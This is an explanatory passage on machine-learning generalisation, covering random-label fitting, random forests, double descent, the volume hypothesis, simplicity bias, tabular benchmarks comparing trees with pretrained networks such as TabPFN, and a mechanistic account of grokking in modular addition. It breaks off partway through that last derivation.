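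At the time, statistical theory mostly bounded the gap between training and test error by some measure of capacity. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how strongly the best-fitting member of a family correlates, on average, with random ±1 labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a family that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity near the maximum of 1, so the bound no longer rules out any test error. The Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with randomly cropped training pictures and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% without them, so these safeguards against overfitting were not the main reason for the good results.

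A network doesn't have to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that one hidden layer of rectified linear units with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs. The network projects the examples onto a line and puts one bend before each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so 103,072 parameters are enough.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining pattern while memorising the random labels. Forests can do the same, and it is easier to see how they do it.

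### A forest's prediction as a weighted average

A fully grown tree can give every training example a leaf of its own, so it reproduces random labels as easily as true ones. Forests therefore pose the same puzzle without any gradient descent. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, approach it by writing the forest's prediction as a weighted average of the training labels:

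$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad s_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i\in L_b(x)\}}{N_b(x)}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of trees, $L_b(x)$ is the leaf of tree $b$ that contains $x$, and $N_b(x)$ is the number of training examples in that leaf. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. (If the trees learn from random resamples, an example that appears twice in a tree's sample counts twice.)

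In the house example, three trees predicted 390, 290 and 310 for the seventh house. Each tree used a single sale, D, E or F, so the forest gives each of these sales a weight of one third and predicts 330. This resembles an average over nearest neighbours, except that the tests in the trees determine which houses count as near. A person can see which sales a prediction depends on, but may not agree that those houses are similar.

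The weights also give a measure of smoothness. For one input, the effective number of neighbours is

$$k(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i(x)^2},$$

which is 3 for the seventh house. For house D itself it is 1 if the trees are fully grown and learn from all six sales, because every tree then puts D in a leaf of its own.

Trees make the same predictions at the training examples but often make different ones between them. If two examples on a line have different labels, any split between them fits perfectly, so its position is arbitrary. Near either example, all the trees make the same prediction. In the middle, some trees predict one label and some the other, and the forest averages them.

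Curth and colleagues measured the effective number of neighbours in forests of fully grown trees, trained without resampling on 500 simulated examples with five inputs. The number stayed at 1 on the training inputs, but on new inputs it increased with the number of trees and with the randomness in how they grew. More trees never increased the error on new inputs, but too much randomness did, because the predictions then averaged over examples that had too little in common.

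### How forests keep noise local

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, call a predictor "spiked-smooth" if it follows noise in small spikes around the noisy examples and is smooth elsewhere. They spread 400 training points evenly over a square where the best prediction was +1 everywhere, but gave 80 randomly chosen points the label −1. All three methods they compared fitted every label, including the 80 wrong ones. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, predicted +1 on 79% of the square. AdaBoost, a boosting method that gives more weight to examples the earlier trees got wrong, predicted +1 on 87%, and a random forest on 94%.

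Each tree in the forest has to separate a noisy point from its surroundings, often with a thin strip. The strips from different trees overlap mainly near the noisy point, so further away the other trees outvote the wrong label.

A tree with no tests would have been perfect in this example, since the right answer never varies. Wyner and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one label was more likely inside a circle and the other was more likely outside it. They made 10% of labels wrong at random, so the lowest possible error was 10%. The forest and AdaBoost each had an error of about 13%, compared with 18% for a single pruned tree and 20% for the nearest-neighbour rule.

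They conclude that these methods work "not in spite, but because of interpolation", meaning an exact fit to every training example. The later measurements by Curth and colleagues don't support that stronger claim. When they limited each tree to 100 or 200 leaves, the forests no longer fitted all 500 examples, yet their error on new cases was virtually the same as that of fully grown forests. In this simulation at least, most of the benefit came from averaging the trees, and the perfect fit did no harm.

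### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that error on new cases can fall a second time as a model grows, a pattern they named double descent. Textbooks had long taught that this error follows a U, because a small model misses the pattern and a large one fits noise. The team trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which is only about 50 hidden units, and then fell as the networks grew further. A network can first fit all the training data at roughly that size, because each of the 4,000 digits has ten outputs to match.

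Their explanation is that a model just large enough to fit the data can do so in very few ways, whereas a larger one can do so in many, some of them smoother. They show this in a simpler model with fixed random hidden units, where training changes only the output weights and always picks the fit with the smallest output weights overall. With 40 rectified linear units, the curve through ten points was jagged and the scaled size of the output weights was about 695. With 4,000 units, the curve was smoother and the size was 159.

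Belkin and colleagues reported the same double descent for forests, but their forest curve combines two changes. They first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the training data, then added more fully grown trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiment and varied leaves and trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, the error followed a U or levelled off as the leaves increased. Adding trees while keeping the number of leaves fixed made the error fall and then level off. The second descent appeared only at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak.

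Adding trees improves a forest through the usual benefit of averaging. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (2021) notes that decades-old statistical theory already explains this benefit. Double descent in forests therefore seems to be mostly an artefact of what the horizontal axis measures.

The 2023 reanalysis covers trees, boosting and linear regression, but not deep networks. In their network experiments, Belkin and colleagues varied only the number of hidden units and the starting weights. Each network below the peak started from the trained weights of a smaller one, and each network above it started from random weights. When they started every network from random weights, the double descent was still visible, with more scatter. The network result is therefore harder to dismiss, and it raises the question of why training ends up at the smoother fits.

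### Drawing weights at random until they fit

The preference may come from the training method. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a test that kept the network and the data fixed and changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Networks trained with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free methods differed somewhat in how well they generalised, but all did far better than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced the optimiser with "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits every training example, and starts again if it does not.

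They trained LeNet, an early image network, with more than 10,000 parameters, to tell two categories of picture apart using 2 to 32 examples. The network was flexible enough to fit the training examples and still get 10,000 test pictures wrong, so fitting the examples did not guarantee accuracy on new pictures. Even so, the random networks did about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy a far larger volume than those that don't, so almost any search will end at one that generalises well.

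The comparison depended on matching networks with similar loss after rescaling their weights. According to the slides for the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, gradient descent would do "much much better" without this matching. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found a problem with the starting weights, which Chiang's group had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large give large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, and gradient descent practically stops. With 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights reached 83.6% accuracy on new digits, and random drawing reached 82.8%. With the smaller, standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Random drawing didn't improve, because multiplying all the weights of a layer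 by the same positive number doesn't change this network's classifications.

Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent from randomly drawn networks that already fitted every training example. Test accuracy went up in almost all cases. Since the architecture, the data and the perfect training accuracy were the same before and after, the improvement must have come from gradient descent.

They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but width made little difference to randomly drawn networks, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made randomly drawn networks generalise worse and did not help those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These depth results hold only for very small training sets. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*,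 a theoretical study from 2025, reports different results for matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the model is a product of weight matrices. It proves that randomly drawn models generalise worse as width increases, so gradient descent is better in some cases, and that they generalise better as depth increases.

### Larger training sets

Drawing random networks until one fits the training labels becomes impossible with more data. A function that assigns ten categories at random would match 600 labels with probability $10^{-600}$, and although random networks do better, they still match far too rarely for this to work. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) therefore estimated what such draws would produce indirectly, using a sampling technique from physics, the Wang–Landau algorithm, on small image networks whose weights could only be +1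 or −1.

The algorithm keeps an estimate $g(A,Q)$ of how many weight settings have training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. It flips a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the accuracies after the change. Each visit raises the estimate for the current pair of accuracies, so the walk moves towards pairs it has visited less. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, $g$ gives their relative numbers. The most common test accuracy among the perfect fits is then what random drawing would almost always produce. For the smallest of the three networks, the results were as follows (Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothes instead of digits).

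| Data | Training examples | Random weights | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient methods generally shrinks as data are added. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with another 2026 study, in which Yang and colleagues used simulation methods from molecular physics on larger training sets. In many cases, typical networks that fit the training data did at least as well as carefully trained ones, though in one example the effect disappeared for wide networks.

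The trend is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Across three networks, two data sets and two gradient methods, all 12 gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples, but only 8 narrowed between 300 and 600, and the remaining gaps were between 5 and 14 percentage points. The gaps also have to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the MNIST rows above, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Architecture and data together seem to account for much of the accuracy, and gradient descent seems to add a useful amount at these sizes. We can't tell from this whether its contribution vanishes with millions of examples and ordinary weights.

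### Why random weights favour simple functions

The volume hypothesis doesn't yet explain much, because how well a network generalises depends on both the network and the target function. Pakman and colleagues would therefore rather start from a bias towards simple functions, which one can measure without a target function.

A preference for simple functions can arise because more weight settings compute them. Suppose a network has five inputs and ten hidden units, and every weight and constant is −1, 0 or 1. A function that needs only two of the units can have output weights of 0 on the other eight. The five input weights and the constant of each unused unit can then take any of the three values without changing the function, which gives $3^{48}$, or about $8\times10^{22}$, equivalent settings. A function that needs all ten units has little such freedom beyond the 3.6 million ways to reorder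 them. If we draw weights at random, the simpler function is far more likely to come up.

Chris Mingard and colleagues measured networks' preference for simple functions in 2025. According to Pakman and colleagues, Mingard's team found that the probability that a network with random weights computes a particular function can fall roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. The team also changed the networks to a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakened the preference for simple functions and made generalisation worse. Because the team altered the preference itself, the result is better evidence than a correlation would be that the preference helps networks generalise.

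Not every network is biased towards simple functions. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied untrained networks with random weights, which rules out any influence from gradient descent. They found that the bias towards simplicity depends on components such as rectified linear units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside a layer). Other choices produce a bias towards complex functions, and a network can be designed with a bias towards any level of complexity. Almost any nonlinearity makes a network universal, but the choice strongly affects which functions random weights produce.

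Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in 2019 that the number of straight pieces, or linear regions, that a network with random weights makes along a line grows on average only in proportion to its number of units. A network with 40 units would typically make tens of pieces, far fewer than the million in Telgarsky's repeated tent. In their experiments, the count also stayed far below the maximum during training, even when the networks had to memorise random labels. Standard training therefore seems to use only a small part of the representational capacity that the size theorems describe.

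A bias toward simple functions can let a model with a huge number of parameters generalise. If random weights produce the target function once in a million draws, then drawing weights until they fit the training examples takes at most about a million draws on average. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a one in 100 million chance of fitting 175 random examples, so the chance of drawing such a function that fits before drawing the target is below 1%. The same calculation, which doesn't involve the number of weights, shows that about 2,230 examples would be enough if the target came up only once in $10^{100}$ draws.

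Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a theorem of this kind for ordinary continuous weights. Consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn evenly from all the settings within fixed limits that fit $n$ examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ already matches the target closely, then with high probability the share of new inputs on which the large network is noticeably wrong is at most about

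$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The proof shows that the small network can be rebuilt inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and that slightly different weights still give nearly the same function.

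The theorem also covers wrong labels, but if a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, it only limits the error of suitably deep networks of width $W$ to about $W\varepsilon$. At a width of 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, whereas the networks of Zhang and colleagues tolerated a much larger share.

A simple function need not rely on the categories people use. In the wolf pictures, a bright white background may well be a simpler function of the pixels than the presence of a wolf, so a bias towards simple functions would favour detecting snow over detecting wolves.

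### Architecture, optimiser or nothing new

Several researchers now treat the architecture and the optimiser as complementary sources of a network's preference for some functions over others. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, says that the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. The study varies the data, model size and training settings but not the type of architecture, because architectures are hard to compare fairly.

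This division understates the role of the architecture, which also makes some of the available functions much more common than others. We cannot assign a percentage of generalisation to each source either. In Peleg and Hein's test, the scale of the starting weights made a large difference even though the architecture and the optimiser stayed the same.

Wilson, whose polynomial example appeared earlier, argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. He reproduces both double descent and the harmless fitting of noise with simple linear models, and points out that older bounds already allow for very large families with a preference. A standard bound of this type assigns every function $f$ a probability $P(f)$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function then satisfies

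$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=50{,}000$, as in CIFAR-10, and $\delta=0.01$, a function that we can describe in 1,000 bits may have a probability of about $2^{-1000}$, and its test error is then at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label the pictures, so for a typical random labelling the functions that fit it have a probability of at most about $10^{-50{,}000}$. The bound then allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. This older theory therefore distinguishes the two runs of the random-label experiment, even though the network is the same in both.

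Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that existing theory is not enough, because networks "optimize and generalize better than these classical approaches can guarantee or explain". They want a theory that quantitatively predicts the course of training from the architecture, the data and the learning rule.

Both sides have a point, because they want a theory to explain different things. The bound explains how a model that can fit anything may still generalise, and Wilson is right that this was never a paradox peculiar to networks. But someone has to specify $P(f)$, and we still depend on experiments for what the bound does not explain, such as why real pictures have labels that trained networks can capture with simple functions, and why changing the starting weights should matter so much.

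## Benchmark comparisons of forests and networks

Forests and networks can both approximate any continuous function, so the existence of a good approximation cannot explain why one predicts better than the other on the same data. The cause must be how many units or examples each one needs, or what its training procedure finds. Benchmarks run many methods on the same collection of data sets, so they are a natural place to look for differences in inductive bias. For a long time, tree-based methods clearly performed best on benchmarks of tabular data.

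The best of these methods was usually boosted trees rather than Breiman's random forest. A forest averages large, independent trees, whereas boosting, as described earlier, adds up small ones. Each new tree $h_m$ fits the remaining errors:

$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\eta\,h_m(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. For the six houses, $F_0$ is the average price, 253. A tree with one test at 100 square metres finds that small houses sold for 77 less than this on average and large ones for 77 more. With $\eta=0.1$, the prediction for large houses rises from 253 to 261, and the next tree fits what is left. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for boosting.

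### Why trees won in 2022

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared random forests and boosted trees with four kinds of network on 45 data sets, with subjects from house sales to particle physics. Most training sets were limited to 10,000 rows. The comparison tried about 400 randomly chosen settings for each data set, which took 20,000 hours of computing. The tree-based methods performed better at every tuning budget. The gap was narrower when all the columns were numerical, but most of it remained.

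To find out why, they changed the data in three ways. In one, they smoothed the target by replacing each training label with a weighted average of the labels around it. Light smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the tree-based methods but hardly affected the networks. Evidently the trees had been using abrupt changes in the target that the networks were missing. A tree can make a jump at any threshold with a single test, whereas a network needs large weights to make a steep step, as in the staircase construction, and gradient descent starts from small ones. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that networks are biased towards slowly varying functions, but think careful training might overcome this.

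They also found that boosted trees lost little accuracy without the less important half of the columns, so real tables contain many columns of little use. Removing these columns narrowed the gap between trees and simple networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

A tree splits on a column only if a test on it beats the tests on all the others. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, one yes/no column that accounts for 1% of the variance in the outcome, and 100 columns of coin flips. The best coin-flip column will typically account for less than 0.1%, so greedy splitting chooses the useful column. This protection weakens further down the tree, because in a branch with only 100 rows a coin-flip column can account for about 7%. A network starts with a random weight on every column and must learn in training to ignore the useless ones. Even for a weighted sum fitted by least squares,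 100 useless columns add about 1% of the noise variance to the error with 10,000 rows, and about 10% with 1,000.

Randomly rotating the inputs replaces each column with a weighted mixture of all the columns and loses no information. After this change, the networks beat the tree-based methods, reversing the original order. Both kinds of model can still closely approximate the rotated target, so universal approximation cannot explain the reversal.

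The direction of the splits can explain why forests do worse when the inputs are rotated. Priebe, Vogelstein and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Machine Learning*, describe both forests and networks as schemes that divide the input space into cells and let the training examples in each cell vote. In an ordinary forest the cell boundaries are parallel to the axes, whereas in a network of rectified linear units they can run in any direction. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, so that a tree needs a single test. If that input and another are rotated together by 45 degrees, the boundary becomes diagonal, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. When the boundary is the diagonal of a square, a staircase of $k$ steps gets $1/(4k)$ of the area wrong, so an error of 1% takes 25 steps and 50 leaves. Each leaf then has far fewer examples to average,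 and the problem gets worse when the rotation mixes more inputs.

A simple network can undo the rotation by rotating its first layer of weights, without extra units. Its usual starting weights also favour no direction, and the steps of gradient descent rotate along with the data. The network therefore learns equally well with or without the rotation, a property called rotation invariance. This is a disadvantage on ordinary tables, because a rotation-invariant method makes no use of the fact that columns such as age and body weight have individual meanings. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that any such method needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Tan and colleagues proved that for greedy trees on favourable targets, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant columns.

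### Learning an inductive bias from synthetic tables

Networks have since overtaken trees on most standard table benchmarks, mainly through a different kind of training. The best-known example is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It is a transformer that takes a whole table as input, including the labelled rows and the new row, and predicts the missing label. Its weights stay the same from one user's table to the next. The 2025 version handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applies the model to explosives and similar substances, notes that using TabPFN takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

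All of the gradient descent happens beforehand, on synthetic tables. A program builds a random structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of some of the others plus noise. Running the model many times gives the rows of a table, and one variable serves as the target. The network's task is to predict hidden labels in a huge number of such tables, with a loss of $-\log q(y\mid x,D)$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to the correct label $y$ for a row $x$, given the labelled rows $D$. If the program generates each target function $f$ with probability $p(f)$, the lowest possible average loss comes from predicting

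$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_f p(y\mid x,f)\,p(f\mid D),\qquad p(f\mid D)\propto p(D\mid f)\,p(f).$$

Each function counts in proportion to how well it fits the labelled rows and how common it was among the synthetic tables.

In the earlier example with three yes/no inputs, parity and the rule "at least one input is 1" both fit all five known labels. If the program generated the second rule nine times as often as parity, and never any other function, the best prediction would be that the input 011 has label 1 with probability 0.9. The preference for the second rule would come entirely from the choice of synthetic tables.

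Random causal models produce tables whose columns have individual roles, and the tables often include irrelevant columns. These properties had favoured trees. Some designers also use trees to generate tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model called Mitra, whose synthetic tables come partly from causal models and partly from tree ensembles.

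The architecture can also make a network more like a tree. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes a version that encodes each value partly by its rank within its column. Replacing a column with its logarithm changes neither the ranks nor the splits that a tree can make on the training rows. The new version also encodes values with sines and cosines, which makes small differences easier to detect. For classification, it combines the training labels using weights that depend on the row being classified, much as a forest's prediction is a weighted average of training labels.

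None of this means that the network infers the causal model behind a user's table. The loss depends only on the predictions, and a network could predict well without representing what causes what.

### TabArena and the standings in 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the main public leaderboard for tabular data. It uses 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053 examined. It rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess, with a random forest at default settings fixed at 1000. A 400-point lead means winning about ten out of eleven comparisons. *TabArena* tried up to 200 random settings for each tunable method and also tested ensembles, which combine the predictions from several settings.

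In 2025 the ranking depended on ensembling. CatBoost came first with tuning alone, but the best networks trained from scratch moved ahead of it when ensembles were used. TabPFN led on the 33 data sets that were small enough for it.

Prior Labs reported these results on all 51 data sets in September 2026. "Avoidable error" is the average percentage by which error would fall if one switched from a given method to the best one for each data set. RealMLP is a fully connected network trained from scratch, and TabFM is Google's pretrained model.

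| Method | Elo | Avoidable error | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, pretrained | 1866 | 7.0% | 1.8 |
| TabFM, pretrained | 1780 | 6.1% | 17 |
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1474 | 14.3% | 2,951 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1404 | 16.4% | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1394 | 16.1% | 1,346 |
| XGBoost, tuned ensemble | 1352 | 17.1% | 693 |
| RealMLP, default settings | 1217 | 19.8% | 10 |
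| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 20.6% | 2.0 |

TabPFN-3.5 would beat the LightGBM ensemble in about 93% of comparisons. A slower variant that does extra computation for each prediction scored higher, at 1910. A random forest with default settings scores 1000 by definition, 178 points below LightGBM with default settings.

The company has an interest in these numbers, and Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) notes that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN also help to run TabArena, though it finds no sign of impropriety. Some outside support comes from Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (2026), which tested 13 models on 19 data sets and ranked a different pretrained model, LimiX-2, first and TabPFN-3.5 third. XGBoost came last, even behind logistic regression, which is surprising enough to suggest that the test did not show it at its best.

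### Small samples

An inductive bias should matter most when there are few examples, because more functions then fit the data. On the 36 TabArena data sets with 500 to 10,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5 scored 1796, the RealMLP ensemble 1455 and the LightGBM ensemble 1372. So even RealMLP, a network trained from scratch, slightly outscored boosted trees at these sizes once it was tuned and ensembled.

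*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets, some with as few as 100 rows. It compares 11 models, including random forests, boosted trees, networks trained from scratch and three pretrained networks. With so few rows, the choice of test rows can easily determine which model scores best, so the study repeats the split into training and test data up to 60 times. The pretrained networks did best both on tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows and on those with 1,000 to 10,000.

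TabPFN can work with a few hundred real rows because it has already been pretrained on a large set of synthetic tables. It only needs the real rows to narrow down which kind of function from pretraining fits the data. Many networks trained from scratch may still need a lot of data where trees do not, as older results suggest.

### Large tables and unfamiliar groups

Pretrained networks do less well on other kinds of table. *Beyond IID* reports that they were significantly better than all other methods on half of the 142 data sets, level with the best on another fifth, and clearly worse on 42. Only two properties of the data significantly predicted a poor result: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital. Table size accounted for the networks' apparent weakness at predicting later cases from earlier ones, since 57% of the tables with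 that task were very large.

Boosted trees still win some of these comparisons. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792. On eICU, another such collection, XGBoost scored 0.792 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.759. TabPFN-3 led on the small diabetes data set, 0.842 to 0.828, but the gap was smaller than the margins of error.

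In the formula for the best prediction, the fit $p(D\mid f)$ outweighs the starting preference $p(f)$ as rows accumulate, so a good preference helps less. This is one reason the pretrained networks' lead shrinks on larger tables, but it does not explain why they fall behind. They may fall behind partly because they were trained too little on long tables, since *TabICLv2*, which presents another pretrained model, calls pretraining on very long inputs prohibitive.

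Prior Labs tried to fix the problem with groups by generating synthetic tables in which the test rows come from a new group. TabPFN-3.5 then matched the best other methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. But the company also changed how the model encodes values, doubled its width, and added each row's group to its inputs, which the original benchmark had removed from some tables, so we can't tell how much the synthetic tables contributed. On BeyondArena's larger tables, tuned ensembles of networks trained from scratch still came first, ahead of TabPFN-3.5 and boosted trees.

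Trees have some practical advantages regardless of their benchmark rank. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) lists fast training, direct handling of categories, tolerance of missing values, and predictions that are easier to explain. Trees also predict quickly. On TabArena, a tuned CatBoost model predicts 1,000 rows in 0.04 seconds, about a tenth of the time that TabPFN-3.5 takes.

### Images and text

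Deep networks have consistently outperformed forests by a wide margin on photographs and raw text. A forest trained on raw pixels can only test the brightness of one pixel at a time. If a cat moves a few pixels to the left, the same tests fall on its background, and the forest has to learn to recognize the cat again in the new position.

Convolutional networks avoid this through weight sharing, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. Suppose a 3-by-3 pattern matters wherever it occurs in a 28-by-28 picture, which gives it 676 possible positions. If 10,000 training pictures each contain the pattern once, at a random position, a method that learns about each position separately has about 15 examples for each. A shared detector has nine weights and learns them from all 10,000 pictures.

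The advantage belongs to this design, not to networks in general. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the fully connected network was far less accurate on new pictures than a convolutional one of about the same size. (The two differed in other ways too, such as depth.)

In a thought experiment, the counterpart to rotating a table is to rearrange the pixels of every picture in the same random order. A forest would do as well as before, apart from chance, because it does not use which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network should lose most of its advantage, because its small patches would now contain unrelated pixels. Weight sharing suits photographs because neighbouring pixels are related and objects can appear anywhere, and neither is true of the columns in a table.

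Networks also learn features, which are intermediate results that later layers can use. A tree has no such layers, but it can use features that a network has learned. If those features indicate ears and fur, a tree may need only a few tests to recognise a cat. Prior Labs describes a benchmark that combines tables with pictures. Methods that cannot process images receive 30 numbers per picture, computed by a separate pretrained image network. TabPFN-3.5 itself relies on such features.

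In *Beyond IID*, the benefit of learned text features depended on the length of the text. A language model converted each piece of text into 32 numbers. With short texts, most models did better with these numbers than with a classical method based on word counts. When texts averaged more than 50 characters, the word counts generally worked better, possibly because 32 numbers are too few to represent a long text.

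### Methods that differ in more than their family

A benchmark compares complete procedures, and the model family is only one part of each. In the TabArena results, the tuned RealMLP ensemble beats LightGBM with default settings by 296 points, but the tuned LightGBM ensemble beats RealMLP with default settings by 187. A comparison that tuned and ensembled only one of the two models could therefore favor either family.

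Pretraining is a larger difference. TabPFN has already learned from a vast number of synthetic tables before it receives the user's data, whereas LightGBM learns only from that data, so comparing them measures the effect of pretraining at least as much as the difference between networks and trees. Comparing RealMLP with LightGBM is fairer because neither is pretrained. With tuned ensembles, RealMLP leads by 70 points, which means it wins about 60% of comparisons. This modest lead reverses the 2022 result. Both families were universal approximators in 2022 and still are, so the change must have come from better training methods, better evaluation or different data.

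A benchmark's average results also depend on which tables its curators consider typical. The 2022 benchmark excluded tables with a deterministic target, such as those about chess and poker, and tables on which a simple linear model did nearly as well as the other models. Erickson and colleagues counted 47 data sets in that benchmark, only 12 of which met their own criteria.

Erickson and colleagues call boosted trees versus deep learning a "false dichotomy", because ensembles that mix the two did better than either alone. Breiman's argument about averaging implies that this can happen only if the two make partly different mistakes. Models with nearly equal scores have therefore learned noticeably different functions, and the scores do not show which one, if either, uses categories people would recognise.

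A benchmark can expose a shortcut if its test data make the shortcut fail. Suppose a model predicts patients' outcomes partly by recognising which hospital they are in. Recognising the hospital raises the model's score if patients from every hospital appear in both the training and the test data, but it doesn't help at a new hospital. *Beyond IID* shows that the choice of split can change how models rank. On two data sets with groups, the rankings from random splits had rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the rankings from the proper splits, where 1 means the same order. To choose the proper split, the curators had to know in advance which groups a model might exploit.

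## Inspection of trained networks and the algorithms found in them

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it in different ways. For instance, the absolute value of a number $x$ is both

$$\max\{0,x\}+\max\{0,-x\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\max\{0,x\}-x,$$

where the final $-x$ comes from a direct connection between input and output. At $x=3$ both formulas give 3. If we delete the unit $\max\{0,x\}$ from each, the sum gives 0 and the difference gives −3.

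Universal approximation theorems and test scores concern only a network's outputs, so neither can distinguish these two networks. The mechanism still matters in practice, because nobody can test a large model on every input. If we knew that a wolf classifier worked by detecting snow, we could predict that it would fail to recognize a wolf on a beach without needing a picture of one.

A single decision tree is easy to read because every path is a list of tests on named inputs. A network's weights have no such labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out which steps it carries out.

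### Addition on a circle

The most complete result of this kind concerns addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks with exact rules like this one. The networks often got every training example right early on but did badly on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, their accuracy on new ones rose sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

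*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out what a network learned when trained on modular addition. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around to 0 at 113. It was trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%), and it received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

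The trained network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. The number's coordinates are then $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

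$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

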